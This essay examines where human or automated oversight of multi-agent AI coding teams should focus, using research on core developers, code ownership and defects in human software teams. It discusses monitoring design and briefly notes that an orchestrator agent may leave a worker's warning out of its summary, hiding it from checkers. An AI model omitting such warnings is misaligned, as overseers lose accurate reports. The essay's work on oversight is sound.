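# Core members in software teams and where to place oversight in AI agent teams

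## Core members, agent teams and the question of where to look

In many software teams, a few people send most of the messages, make most of the changes and have much of the knowledge their colleagues need. Researchers call them core developers. Licorish and MacDonell (2014), in *Understanding the attitudes, knowledge sharing behaviors and task performance of core developers*, found that 15 core developers resolved nearly three quarters of the tasks that ten IBM teams undertook.

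Software companies now also give work to teams of AI agents. An agent is a program in which a large language model picks an action, such as reading a file, running a command or editing code, receives the result and picks again. An agent team is several agents working on one software task, each with its own context, the text the model can draw on at that moment. Somebody has to supervise the team, and if it has core members as human teams do, checking those agents first seems natural. That inference has several steps, and each needs its own evidence.

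### More output than anyone can read

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 agents write a compiler. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they generated 140 million output tokens and produced 100,000 lines of code. At three quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 7,000 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work, to read all of that output.

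Sixteen agents is a small team by current standards. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how hundreds of agents at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said in a talk that Fortune (2026) covered that he was managing a few hundred agents that morning and manages thousands or tens of thousands on some days.

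Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools and found that code review became the bottleneck when firms used agents. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code, and only 20% reported logging or auditing their agents' actions. The sample was not representative, but the low rate of logging is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise by watching the core, because nobody can tell which agents belong to the core without a record of who sent what to whom.

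One response is to stop asking people to read code at all. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should inspect it instead, because human review does not scale and provides no genuine assurance. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that when one model writes a change and another approves it, it is unclear what independent evidence remains. It proposes heavier review for riskier changes, since having a human read every line would limit the agents' output to human reading speed.

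Under both positions, someone still has to choose what to check. An automated checker may cost less per line than a person, but it still costs something and misses some problems, and a person has to decide which of its alarms deserve attention. Here, oversight means inspection of agents' messages, actions or code by a person or an automated checker that can stop or correct the work. A checkpoint is a place in the workflow where that inspection happens.

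### How people arrange agent teams

Each agent has only its own context, so a fact one agent finds reaches another only through a message, a file or a third agent that passes it on. The person who sets up the team decides which of these routes exist. In the software behind *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), for instance, a single settings file lists each agent's role, its tools and the other agents it can contact.

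**Orchestrator and workers.** An orchestrator is an agent that splits up the work, assigns the parts to other agents and collects the results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with this arrangement for most uses, and the company's coding tool, Claude Code, follows it. The weakness is that the workers do not communicate with each other. If a worker checking a program for security holes finds a login flaw that affects another worker's analysis of the program's design, the orchestrator has to recognise the connection and pass the finding along. Anthropic warns that after several such handoffs critical details are "often lost or summarized away". In larger systems, workers can start workers of their own, which adds more handoffs.

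In a **pipeline**, each agent carries out one step and hands its result to the next, so it mostly needs to agree with its neighbours. In one variant, a central router delivers each event to the agents subscribed to that kind of event. If the router drops an event, nothing crashes, but the work does not happen.

In a team of **equal peers**, no agent is in charge. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied the smallest case, two agents with separate requests that touch the same code. When the obvious solutions to the two requests clashed, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests satisfied both in 62% of cases. Two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, did so in 16%. Each agent generally passed the tests for its own request, so an overseer who inspected either agent alone would often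 have found nothing wrong.

Some agent teams coordinate by reading and writing shared files. In Carlini's project, which had no orchestrator, an agent claimed a task by placing a small text file in a shared folder. Cursor's first design was similar, but according to Lin, twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for one another's locks. A version without locks was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then switched to planners that create tasks, workers that complete them and a judge that decides whether to continue.

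Real systems often mix these arrangements. The arrangement gives some idea of where to expect a core, since an orchestrator that relays everything is central by design, while a pipeline may not have a core. An agent's job title is a poor guide, however. Destefanis and Aste (2026) found in *When Agents Coordinate* that naming an agent "coordinator" in its prompt did not create a communication hub.

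### Core members, hubs and gatekeepers

A core member is one of the few people who account for a disproportionate share of a team's messages, changes or both. A peripheral member contributes little, or only locally. Both definitions depend on how unequal the contributions are, and two numbers measure this inequality.

Take an invented team of five agents, A to E, which send 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 messages. The top member's share is 60%. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, takes everyone into account. For *n* members with contributions *x*, add up the gaps between every pair of members and divide by *n* times the total:

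G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (n × Σ xᵢ), counting each pair once in the upper sum.

A's gaps to the others are 40, 50, 55 and 55, which total 200. B's gaps to C, D and E total 40, C's gaps to D and E total 10, and D and E are equal. All the gaps sum to 250, and 250 ÷ (5 × 100) gives a Gini of 0.5.

If all five members sent 20 messages each, the Gini would be 0. If A sent all 100, it would be 0.8, the maximum for a team of five. The maximum approaches 1 as teams grow, so the Gini of a team of five is not directly comparable with that of a team of fifty. Teams with different numbers of leading members can also have the same Gini. A team whose members send 44, 44, 7, 3 and 2 messages has a Gini of exactly 0.5, the same as the first team, but it has two leading members instead of one. It is therefore useful to report the top share alongside the Gini.

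Neither number measures who talks to whom. To study that, researchers draw the team as a network and compute each member's centrality, a measure of how well placed the member is in it. The simplest such measure is degree, the number of partners a member has. A hub is a member with far more links or traffic than the rest, whatever its title. Destefanis and Aste link two agents only if at least one sent two or more messages to the other, so that a single greeting does not count. They also include files in the network, because one agent can write a file once and many can read it. In a team that coordinates through a shared specification, the specification itself may have the most links.

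A knowledge gatekeeper is a member through whom much of the information that others need must pass. In human teams, the busiest communicators and the gatekeepers have tended to be the same people, but this may not hold in agent teams. In the invented team, E sends only five messages but might be the only agent that has read the customer's data format. Agents that start with no information can also send the most messages. Destefanis and Aste ran eight-agent teams on a task with only four parts, and the four agents without a part sent 62% of all messages because they had to ask the others for everything. A count of messages would have put those four in the core, although they began with none of the specification.

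### Three claims that are easy to run together

The idea that an overseer can use the core to decide where to look combines three claims: that a core forms, that an error in the core does more harm than the same error elsewhere, and that errors tend to begin in the core. Any of them could be true without the others. An agent might be the hub of its team and also its most reliable member, in which case its mistakes would be rare but harmful.

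Researchers can tell whether a team has a core by counting each member's contributions. For human teams, the counts come from repositories, which store a project's code changes and discussions. For agent teams, they come from logs of messages and file edits, in both experiments and deployed systems. A team has a core if a few members account for a large share of this activity, but these counts do not measure the core's mistakes.

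Errors by central members plausibly do more harm because a wrong instruction from an orchestrator reaches every worker. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) lists errors that spread through the management chain among the drawbacks of hierarchy. But when more agents read a message, there are also more chances for one of them to spot the mistake. This is hard to settle from records of ordinary work, because central members may also get harder tasks, which would make their errors look worse regardless of their position. In planted-error experiments, researchers avoid this problem by inserting a mistake at a chosen agent, measuring how far it spreads, then repeating the run with the mistake at another agent.

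Defect studies trace faults in human teams back to their source, and post-mortems do the same for failed agent runs. Fault counts can mislead, though, if they ignore how many changes each member made. If member A makes 60 of a team's 100 changes and 6 of its 10 faults, A's rate is one fault in ten changes, the same as everyone else's. An overseer who read only A's changes would find faults no faster than one who read changes at random.

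Some faults also can't be attributed to a single member. An interface is the point where one member's work must fit another's, such as a shared data format or a rounding rule. In one of Destefanis and Aste's experiments, eight agents each owned one step of a calculation, and all ten runs failed because two neighbouring agents disagreed about whether to round at every step or once at the end. A ranking by centrality lists individual agents, so it would not show this disagreement.

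### What a check is worth

The three claims matter to an overseer only if they affect where the overseer spends limited time. The following rule is an illustration that does not come from any study, and the figures in the example are invented.

Value of a check = (chance of a fault × harm if missed × chance of catching it) ÷ cost of checking

If harm and checking effort are both measured in hours, the result is the expected hours of repair saved per hour of checking. A check that scores below 1 takes more time than it saves. A fault counts as caught only if it is found in time, because finding it after the code has gone live prevents little harm.

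Suppose an overseer could read all of A's messages. The chance of a fault is 2%, a missed fault would waste 40 hours, the overseer would catch it half the time, and the reading takes two hours. The value of this check is 0.02 × 40 × 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.2 hours saved per hour of checking. Suppose the overseer tests the handover between D and E instead. The chance of a fault there is 20%, a missed fault would waste 10 hours, the overseer would catch it 80% of the time, and the test takes half an hour, so the value is 3.2. Testing the handover is worth sixteen times as much per hour, although a fault at A does four times the damage. A missed fault at A would have to waste 640 hours for the two checks to be worth the same.

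Developers already seem to weigh such considerations. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, which is a judgement about harm. The survey also found that 57% wanted a pause when the instructions were ambiguous, which is closer to a judgement about where faults arise. Of the respondents, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding.

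Centrality mainly affects harm, because a well-connected agent can pass a mistake to more of the team. It affects the other terms indirectly, and the effect can go either way. A busy agent has more chances to make a mistake but may make them at a lower rate. A hub gathers evidence about many agents in one place, which helps a checker, but if an orchestrator has left a worker's warning out of its summary, a checker who reads only the summary will not see that anything is missing. A hub also produces the most text, so checking all of it takes the most time. Here the choice of checkpoint may matter as much as the choice of agent. If the overseer spent a quarter of an hour reading only A's initial division of the work and still had an even chance of catching the fault, the value of checking A would rise from 0.2 to 1.6.

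## Repository studies of human teams: how much the core does

An overseer can use a team's core as a guide only if the team has a core. The most detailed evidence on human teams comes from Jazz, IBM's system for managing software projects. Developers could change source code only after someone opened a work item, an entry for a single task such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. They discussed the task in messages attached to the entry, and a log recorded what happened to it. IBM required project communication to go through Jazz, so the same record shows who talked and who did the work.

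Licorish and MacDonell (2013), in *The True Role of Active Communicators*, studied ten of the 94 teams covered by the records they obtained for June 2005 to June 2008. The ten teams had 1,201 tasks and exchanged 5,563 messages. They had 394 places, filled by 146 people, many of whom worked in several teams. Team size ranged from 16 to 90 members. One project lasted 59 days and another nearly three years.

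### Fifteen people out of 146

Licorish and MacDonell first defined a team's core members as those who had posted messages on at least a third of its tasks. Only 14 of the 394 team memberships met this threshold, and one team had no core members at all, so the researchers relaxed the rule and took the top two communicators in each team. This gave 20 core memberships, held by 15 people: eight programmers, five team leaders and two project managers. Some were well below the original threshold, such as the second core member of the project management team, who had posted on only 16% of its tasks.

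On average across the ten teams, the core created 41.1% of the tasks, resolved 74.5% of them and made 69.7% of the changes to them. These averages give a team with 30 tasks the same weight as a team with 214. When teams are weighted by their number of tasks, the core created 39% and resolved 76%, so the result is not due to the small teams.

The table lists the teams in order of the core's share of messages. These shares come from counts in Licorish and MacDonell's 2014 study of the same teams.

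| Team's work | Members | Tasks | Core's share of messages | Tasks created | Task changes | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project management | 90 | 210 | 22% | 29% | 73% | 64% |
| Documentation | 29 | 30 | 30% | 27% | 67% | 20% |
| Code | 39 | 214 | 33% | 36% | 49% | 61% |
| Code | 48 | 122 | 34% | 16% | 62% | 73% |
| Code | 19 | 50 | 46% | 60% | 94% | 98% |
| Code | 48 | 207 | 48% | 40% | 85% | 94% |
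| User interface | 47 | 112 | 53% | 49% | 58% | 67% |
| User interface | 33 | 54 | 56% | 44% | 67% | 80% |
| Code | 16 | 91 | 65% | 44% | 64% | 91% |
| Code | 25 | 111 | 70% | 66% | 78% | 97% |

In every team except documentation, the core's share of resolved tasks was larger than its share of messages. The core also resolved far more tasks than it created, or was at least credited with resolving them. In several of these teams, other people must have created most of the tasks the core resolved. In one team, for instance, the core created 16% of the tasks and resolved 73%.

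### How much of this the method builds in

The researchers used messages to identify the core, so the core's 46% share of messages is unsurprising. The two busiest communicators in any team will send more than an equal share. The task figures are a better test because the researchers didn't use them to select the core, but they are not fully independent of the selection. A developer who fixes a bug has a reason to post a message on that bug's entry, and that message counts towards membership of the core.

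The project management team gives some idea of how strong this effect is. Its two core members posted on at most 92 of the 210 tasks between them, yet the core resolved about 135. If that figure covers only those two people, they resolved at least about 43 tasks without posting anything. That would mean posting and resolving were different activities, but closing dozens of tasks without comment looks more like administration than development.

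Core members who sent more messages did not reliably make more task changes. Licorish and MacDonell found a correlation of 0.13 between the two, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If there were no real relationship, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 42% of the time. Message counts helped identify people who did a lot of the work, but they were a poor way to rank those people.

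In the 2014 study, a "task change" was a log entry showing that a person had created, modified or resolved a work item. Licorish and MacDonell preferred this measure to lines of code, which reward developers who write long-winded code. But counting log entries can also distort a person's contribution. Closing fifty duplicate bug reports counts as fifty resolutions, while rewriting the storage layer under one work item counts as one. Licorish and MacDonell acknowledge that minor changes and duplicates could make a person look more productive than they were.

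Seven of the 15 core members were team leaders or project managers. Planning is part of a team leader's job, so some of the tasks they created or closed may reflect their duties. Licorish and MacDonell accept that management structure may confound the figures, but managers were not much more common in the core than in the teams it came from. Programmers made up 53% of the core and held 44% of all places, team leaders 33% and 29%, and project managers 13% and 7%. With only 15 people, differences of this size mean little. The programmers' task shares alone would better measure who did the development work.

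The researchers chose the ten teams to cover different kinds of work and different amounts of communication. They report that no new patterns appeared after the third team, but all the teams worked for one company and used one development method. The record may also have gaps. *Exploring the links between software development task type, team attitudes* (2021), which also uses Jazz data, acknowledges that developers could have communicated in ways the researchers could not see. A developer who mostly answered questions by telephone would therefore look peripheral in the data.

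My reading of these caveats would be a matter of degree.

 None of them makes the core disappear, but they leave open how much of its share was development and how much was administration.

### Whether core members were gatekeepers

Licorish and MacDonell looked at what people wrote, because counts of messages and tasks cannot show whether colleagues depended on the core for information. They counted types of words to infer attitudes, and in the 2013 study they had three coders classify all 460 messages from one user-interface team. The coders sorted the 1,165 utterances they identified into 13 categories, such as questions, answers, information, ideas, suggestions and instructions, with 81% agreement.

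Two of this team's 33 members belonged to the core, and they sent 56% of the messages. They wrote 58% of the utterances that shared information (273 of 471), 51% of those that discussed ideas (66 of 129), 50% of the suggestions (51 of 103) and 86% of the instructions (76 of 88). Their share of the information was roughly what their message volume would predict, and their shares of the ideas and suggestions were slightly lower. Per message, they gave about five times as many instructions as the other members did.

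In 2014, Licorish and MacDonell followed six core members, two from each of three teams, through four equal periods of their projects. The six made 60% of their coded contributions in the two middle periods. They gave most of their answers then, and shared the most information, ideas and suggestions in the third period. They asked the most questions in the last period, when they made 35% of their simple requests for information. The six also sent 57% of their messages in the middle periods, so they shared more knowledge then mostly because they were writing more.

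When core members made more task changes, they also shared more information (correlation 0.79) and gave more answers (0.69). Both correlations are based on twelve data points, and a busy period would raise all of these counts together, so they do not show that working on tasks made people better sources of knowledge.

These findings don't establish that information had to pass through the core, which is what makes someone a gatekeeper. *Communication and Personality Profiles of Global Software Developers* (Licorish and MacDonell, 2015) came closer to testing that. Core members had posted on an average of 48% of their team's tasks, compared with 7% for their teams overall. The difference is statistically significant, but the researchers had selected the core by this same measure. Closeness is more informative. It depends on how many steps separate a person from everyone else when a shared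 task counts as a link. Core members did not differ significantly from their teams in closeness, but the scores were all between 0 and 0.06, which left little room for a difference to appear.

The researchers then deleted two core members, who had sent 70% of their team's messages, from that team's network. The remaining members were still connected through the tasks they shared, but on nearly a third of the tasks, the two core members were the only people who had posted.

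In that team, the core was the only visible source of knowledge about particular tasks, but it did not control the links between other people. This matters for oversight because a list of contributors to each task would show which tasks only one or two people understood, while a ranking of members by their links would not. The list is only a rough guide, since posting on a task does not prove that someone could take it over.

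### Apache and the liaisons

Work is at least as concentrated in open-source software, where anyone may read the code and propose changes. Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb (2002) examined the Apache web server in *Two case studies of open source software development*. The core, the top 15 of its 388 contributors, made over 83% of the recorded changes but only 66% of those that responded to problem reports.

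These figures can be roughly compared with Gini coefficients, because a Gini is at least the core's share of the activity minus its share of the members. For Apache, the top 15 were 4% of contributors, so the Gini for changes was at least 0.79. In the most concentrated Jazz team, two of 25 members sent 70% of the messages, so the Gini for messages was at least 0.62. The true values are higher unless contributions were equal among core members and equal among everyone else.

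Cataldo and Herbsleb (2008), in *Communication networks in geographically distributed software development*, followed one distributed project for 39 months. Over time, a group of developers became the liaisons between teams and locations. These developers carried the communication load and also contributed the most to development, so here, as in Jazz, the people who talked most did more than coordinate.

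However, that overlap depends on how a company arranges its communication. *Communication patterns in geographically distributed software development and engineers' contributions* (2008) compares projects at two companies. In one, liaisons emerged informally and did the most development work. In the other, the company had formalised communication between sites, and the developers who handled it were less productive. Two projects are too few to establish that the formal roles caused the difference, but the second shows that a communication hub need not be a main contributor.

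### Projects without a single centre

In *Hierarchy and centralization in Free and Open Source Software team communications* (2006), Crowston and Howison analysed 62,110 bug reports from 122 large, active projects. Only some of the teams were highly centralized, but most were quite hierarchical. In an earlier paper, *The social structure of free and open source software development* (2005), they found that larger teams tend to be less centralized.

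Centralization measures how far communication runs through one person. In Howison, Inoue and Crowston's *Social dynamics of free and open source team communications*, the scale runs from 0, where everybody has spoken with everybody, to 1, where one person has spoken with everybody and the others have spoken only with that person. The average across 120 projects was 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A project with a low score may still have a core made up of several busy people.

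Large projects could get low scores because they split into modules with a different person at the centre of each, since nobody can follow every bug. They may also have had several leaders in succession, who look like simultaneous centres when researchers combine years of messages into one network. To test this, Howison and colleagues measured each project in overlapping 90-day windows. If succession were the main explanation, scores within windows should have been higher than scores for whole projects, but overall they were not. Most projects had only one person at the centre throughout, and larger projects were no more likely to change that person than smaller ones. Modules are therefore the more plausible explanation, so a search for the one or two busiest people in a large project could miss the people at the centre of whole parts of it.

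Debian, a free operating system built by volunteers, is another exception. Sowe and colleagues studied knowledge sharing on its mailing lists and, according to Licorish and MacDonell's summary, found that no individual dominated. This finding is limited as counter-evidence, since a group of twenty could have done most of the sharing without any one of them dominating.

How centralized a team appears can also depend on whether a study uses its bug tracker or its mailing list. *Social Dynamics of FLOSS Team Communication Across Channels* (Wiggins, Howison and Crowston, 2008) found that centralization varied between a project's communication channels. Some coordination leaves no messages. *Coordination without discussion* describes developers who built software together with little explicit communication, apparently by responding to traces of each other's work in shared files. Agents that claim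 tasks through files in a shared folder, as Carlini's did, coordinate in much the same way, so counting their messages would miss most of their coordination.

### Why a core forms among people

**Experience** is the most obvious reason. In the projects Howison and colleagues studied, most participants were active in only 10 to 20% of the periods, and the most common pattern was to appear in just one. The few who stayed had time to learn things that nobody had written down. If an agent team starts a new session for every task, no agent gains much experience, and the knowledge that would make a person central collects in the shared files instead. An agent that runs for the whole project might still gain something like seniority.

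Reputation can reinforce an early lead. Howison and colleagues describe contribution as crucial to leadership in open-source projects, partly because these projects rely on volunteers and value merit. People who give useful answers are likely to receive more questions, which makes them more central. This could happen among agents only if they differed in ability and had some record of who had done good work. Copies of the same model with the same instructions may differ only in what they have read. Agents in a team that mixes strong and weak models do differ in ability, but they may have no way to find out which are stronger.

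Mockus and colleagues suggest that roles differ in volunteer projects partly because people have different amounts of free time. Limited time also restricts how much any central person can do. Licorish and MacDonell summarise a study of Jazz by Ehrlich and Cataldo, which found that developers performed better when they were central within their own team, but worse when their networks extended across several teams. Agents have no other commitments, so unequal free time should not create a core among them. But their contexts are limited, so an orchestrator that reads every worker's output may face a similar limit on how much it can do.

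**Authority** can make someone central regardless of their experience or ability. Oliva and colleagues point out that, despite the rhetoric about openness, projects limit access to their technical core, the components that the rest of the software depends on. In Jazz, formal rank alone did not make people central. Project managers produced only 2.4% of the utterances in the user-interface team whose messages Licorish and MacDonell coded, and programmers often led communication in teams that had formal leaders.

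An orchestrator is central because whoever set up the team put it there, not because of its experience or good work. It is more like the developers the second company appointed to handle communication between its sites than the liaisons who emerged in the first company. The large number of messages it handles is therefore not evidence that it does most of the development.

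## Defect studies of human teams: do faults come from the core?

An overseer who knows that a few people do most of a team's work still does not know where the mistakes are. In the Jazz teams, the core resolved about three quarters of the tasks, but that count does not show how many of the fixes later broke. Researchers who study defects usually start from the code. They count the faults later found in a file or program and look up who had changed it. Most of their results are therefore about parts of the software, and a claim about people requires a further inference.

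### Components with many occasional contributors

Code ownership is the share of a component's changes made by its most active contributor. If that developer made 80 of the 100 changes to a file, the file's ownership is 80%. In *Don't Touch My Code!*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues compared ownership with failures in Windows Vista and Windows 7. They measured both for each binary, a compiled file such as a .dll or .exe. They classed developers who made more than 5% of a binary's changes as major contributors and those who made less as minor contributors.

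The table shows some of their rank correlations, which Wilson (2011) reproduces in a review of the study. A negative value means that binaries with a higher score tended to have fewer failures.

| Measure of a binary | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
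| Number of all contributors | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Number of major contributors | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| Top contributor's share (ownership) | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Size | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Binaries with many minor contributors had more failures, even after the researchers controlled for other known influences on quality. The correlations in the last column are all weak because many Windows 7 binaries had no reported failures yet. However, the first two rows are almost identical, so these correlations cannot show whether the problem is minor contributors in particular or a large number of contributors of any kind.

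A core member who makes a quick change to somebody else's component counts as a minor contributor there, so minor contributors are not necessarily peripheral members. Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015), in *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects*, point out that most Windows developers were major contributors to at least one component. The Windows result therefore concerns people working on code they rarely touch, whatever their standing in the team. The Windows study's recommendations fit this reading, as they include reviewing minor contributors' changes more closely and giving components with low ownership priority in testing.

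### Where the ownership result weakened

*Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) repeated the analysis on six releases of four Microsoft products: Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. It examined single files and directories instead of binaries, because a binary can contain hundreds of files and a team can do little with the knowledge that a binary lacks a clear owner. It classed a file as weakly owned if no one person had made at least half of its changes.

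Weakly owned files had about six times as many bugs on average as files with a strong owner. The weakly owned files were concentrated in a few places, with none in 90% of directories. This makes them easier for an overseer to check, but ownership left many bugs unexplained. The researchers trained a model to pick out buggy files from ownership data alone. In the median release, 74% of the files it flagged had at least one bug, but it flagged only 38% of the files that had one. These figures leave out files with a single edit, which have a strong owner by definition. An overseer who read only the flagged files would waste little time but would miss most of the buggy files.

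Interviews with Office engineers explained some of the weak ownership. Office discouraged strong ownership, and engineers there made sure an expert on the area knew about and approved each change. They worried about files whose list of contributors surprised them, but not about files they expected many people to edit. The ownership figure is the same whether a group shares responsibility for a file or nobody takes responsibility for it.

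The result weakened further outside Microsoft. In *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Falleri and Blanc studied seven Java projects and, by their later account, found no significant correlations between code ownership and bugs found after release. For the 2015 paper, Foucault and colleagues built a more careful dataset from seven projects in six programming languages, reading the changes by hand to identify real bug fixes. In this dataset, modules with more minor contributors did have more bug fixes, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.80.

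But in each of these projects, the number of minor contributors had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the number of developers, so sorting developers into major and minor added nothing. When the researchers put the remaining measures into one statistical model, the best predictor was always the number of lines, changes or developers. The top contributor's share made a negligible difference in five of the seven projects.

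Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, had already found that the relationship between ownership and quality was strongest in Windows Vista, weaker in the programming environment Eclipse and weakest in the Firefox browser. They suggest that team size matters more than ownership in projects that work in an open-source style.

Counting authors may also miss some of the people who understand a file. *Code Ownership Revisited* (2016) examines both authorship and code review in six releases of two large open-source systems, Qt and OpenStack. Between 67% and 86% of developers had written none of a module's changes but had still contributed to it by reviewing code. A file with one author may therefore have several reviewers who know it well, and an ownership measure based on authorship would not distinguish it from a file that only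 one person has read.

### Crowded files and security holes

Having many contributors could plausibly make code safer. Open-source developers call this idea Linus's law: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Meneely tested it by extending earlier work with Laurie Williams to three projects: the Linux kernel, the programming language PHP and Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Meneely counted how many developers had changed each file in the 16 to 24 months before a release, then checked which files later needed a security fix.

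Vulnerable files had more developers than other files in all three projects. In Linux, 44.4% of the files that nine or more developers had changed were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the rest. But only 9.5% of the vulnerable files had that many developers. A lower threshold finds more of them but gives reviewers more files to read. The next table uses thresholds that Meneely set to select about a tenth of each project's files.

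| Project | Minimum developers | Vulnerable files found | Minimum changes | Vulnerable files found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 4 | 53.0% | 9 | 54.8% |
| PHP | 5 | 63.4% | 13 | 60.5% |
| Wireshark | 5 | 57.6% | 18 | 38.5% |

A random tenth of the files would contain about a tenth of the vulnerable ones, so the number of developers was a useful guide. In Linux and PHP, though, counting changes worked about as well. Much of the apparent effect of having many developers could arise because files that change often tend to have both more developers and more vulnerabilities. Most of the selected files had no known vulnerability. Among those selected by developer count, the share was 69% in PHP and nearly 89% in Linux.

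Meneely also measured whether a file connected groups of developers who otherwise rarely worked on the same code, which is close to the idea of an interface between teams. In Linux, vulnerable files scored nearly seven times as high on this measure as other files. But choosing a tenth of the files by this measure found only 31% to 47% of the vulnerable ones, fewer than choosing them by the number of developers.

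*Can Developer-Module Networks Predict Failures?* (2008) describes a related test on Vista. The researchers drew a network linking developers to the binaries they had changed. A binary was central if many people worked on it and those people also worked on many other binaries. Central binaries failed more often than binaries at the edge of the network.

This finding is about central binaries, so it is not evidence for watching central people. Forty developers who each change a binary once can make it central even if none of them is a core member. The finding supports starting oversight from a list of shared files, but it does not show which developers made the mistakes.

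### The management chart

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili asked whether the reporting lines above developers could predict failures. They calculated eight measures for each of 3,404 Vista binaries, including how many engineers had changed it, how many of them had left the company and how far down the management tree its owner sat. The owner here is the manager whose staff made more than 75% of the edits.

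In their invented example, a binary has 250 edits. Engineers under one manager, two levels below the head of a division, made 190 of them, or 76%, which makes that manager the owner. If the edits had come evenly from several divisions, only the head of the company would have met the threshold, and nobody close to the code would have had clear authority over a risky fix.

When a model using all eight measures flagged a binary as failure-prone, it was correct about 86% of the time, and it found 84% of all the failure-prone binaries. The corresponding figures were 79% and 80% for a model based on how much the code had changed, and 74% and 63% for one based on bugs found before release.

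Part of this success may have little to do with management, because the eight measures include counts of engineers and edits, which predict bugs well on their own in other studies. Greiler and colleagues counted the managers at a given level whose staff worked on a file, and found only weak correlations with bugs, between −0.10 and 0.36. Their results don't directly contradict the Vista figures, because they studied individual files and defined their measures differently, but they do make the management chart a less certain guide to bugs than the Vista figures suggest.

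### Faults in the core's own changes

A few studies come closer to testing whether core members make more mistakes. Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *Why Software Projects need Heroes*, examined 1,037 projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Their "heroes" are the small group who account for 80% or more of the code contributions or of the discussion, so they are core members in the sense used here. The heroes' changes led to far fewer bugs than other developers' changes.

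There is similar evidence from industry. *Predicting failures with developer networks and social network analysis* (2008) covers a Nortel networking product with over three million lines of code. According to Meneely, who worked on the study, files were more likely to fail if developers outside the centre of the network had changed them.

Some results conflict with this. Foucault and colleagues cite work by Rahman and Devanbu, who examined individual lines of code and found that those involved in bugs were strongly associated with a single developer's contribution. That conflicts with the idea that having many contributors causes faults, though the single developer need not be a core member. *We Don't Need Another Hero?* (2017), which covers 661 public and 171 company projects, reports that relying on heroes made no significant difference to how quickly projects closed bugs, but closing speed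 doesn't measure how many bugs a project creates.

Core members may cause most of a team's faults even if they make fewer mistakes per change, because they make more changes. In an invented example, core members make 80 of a team's 100 changes, and one in 20 of those is faulty. Peripheral members make the other 20, and one in 10 is faulty. The core produces four faults and the peripheral members two. An overseer with time to read only 20 changes would expect to find two faults by reading the peripheral members' changes and one by reading 20 of the core's. But reading only the peripheral members' changes would let four of the six faults through.

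### What the correlations leave open

These defect studies all concern human organisations, and they report correlations because nobody assigned developers to files at random. A file's difficulty may both attract many developers and cause many bugs, in which case giving the file a single owner would do little to reduce bugs.

Causation could also run backwards, since a bug brings in people to fix it. Greiler and colleagues left bug fixes out when they measured ownership, and got similar results when they included them. Meneely counted developers before the release and vulnerabilities after it. These precautions help establish the order of events, but they do not remove the effect of difficulty.

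The usual explanation for the ownership result is that occasional contributors know too little about the code. It is unclear how this applies to AI agents. An agent that starts each session with an empty context may be an occasional contributor to every file, including the ones it wrote yesterday. But it can also read a whole file and its history before making a small change, which a busy person may not do. Counting the contributors to a file would still be easy in an agent team, but the human figures are no reason to expect the same error rates.

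### Finding the missing conversations

A file that many developers edit is a rough sign that they need to coordinate. Marcelo Cataldo and colleagues introduced a more direct measure, socio-technical congruence, in 2006. It compares who needs to coordinate, given how the parts of the software depend on each other, with who actually does. A gap is a pair of people who depend on each other's work but do not communicate.

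In an invented team of three, Ana writes an order form, Ben writes the program that turns orders into invoices, and Chloe writes the ledger that records the invoice totals. Ben's program needs the data from Ana's form, and Chloe's ledger needs the totals from Ben's program.

| Pair | Does one person's code depend on the other's? | Messages between them |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Yes | 40 |
| Ana and Chloe | No | 25 |
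| Ben and Chloe | Yes | 0 |

Two pairs need to coordinate and only one does, so congruence is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. Ben and Chloe are the pair that doesn't. Ben might send totals that include tax while Chloe's ledger adds tax again, the same kind of mismatch as the rounding disagreement between two of Destefanis and Aste's agents. Ana is the hub and takes part in all 65 messages, but an overseer could read every one without learning what Ben and Chloe each assume about tax.

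In a real project, people change many files, so the list of pairs comes from a calculation:

R = A × D × Aᵀ

A is a table with a row for each person and a column for each file, and each entry counts that person's changes to that file. D has a 1 wherever one file depends on another, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. If the entry in R for two different people is above zero, one of them has changed a file that depends on a file the other has changed. The researcher then checks each such pair against the record of messages.

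A gap is worth checking, but it may be harmless. Ana could have told Chloe how Ben handles tax, or Chloe could have read it in a specification Ben wrote. The method also needs a complete list of dependencies. If two programs must follow the same tax rule but neither calls the other, an automatic scan of the code may not link them.

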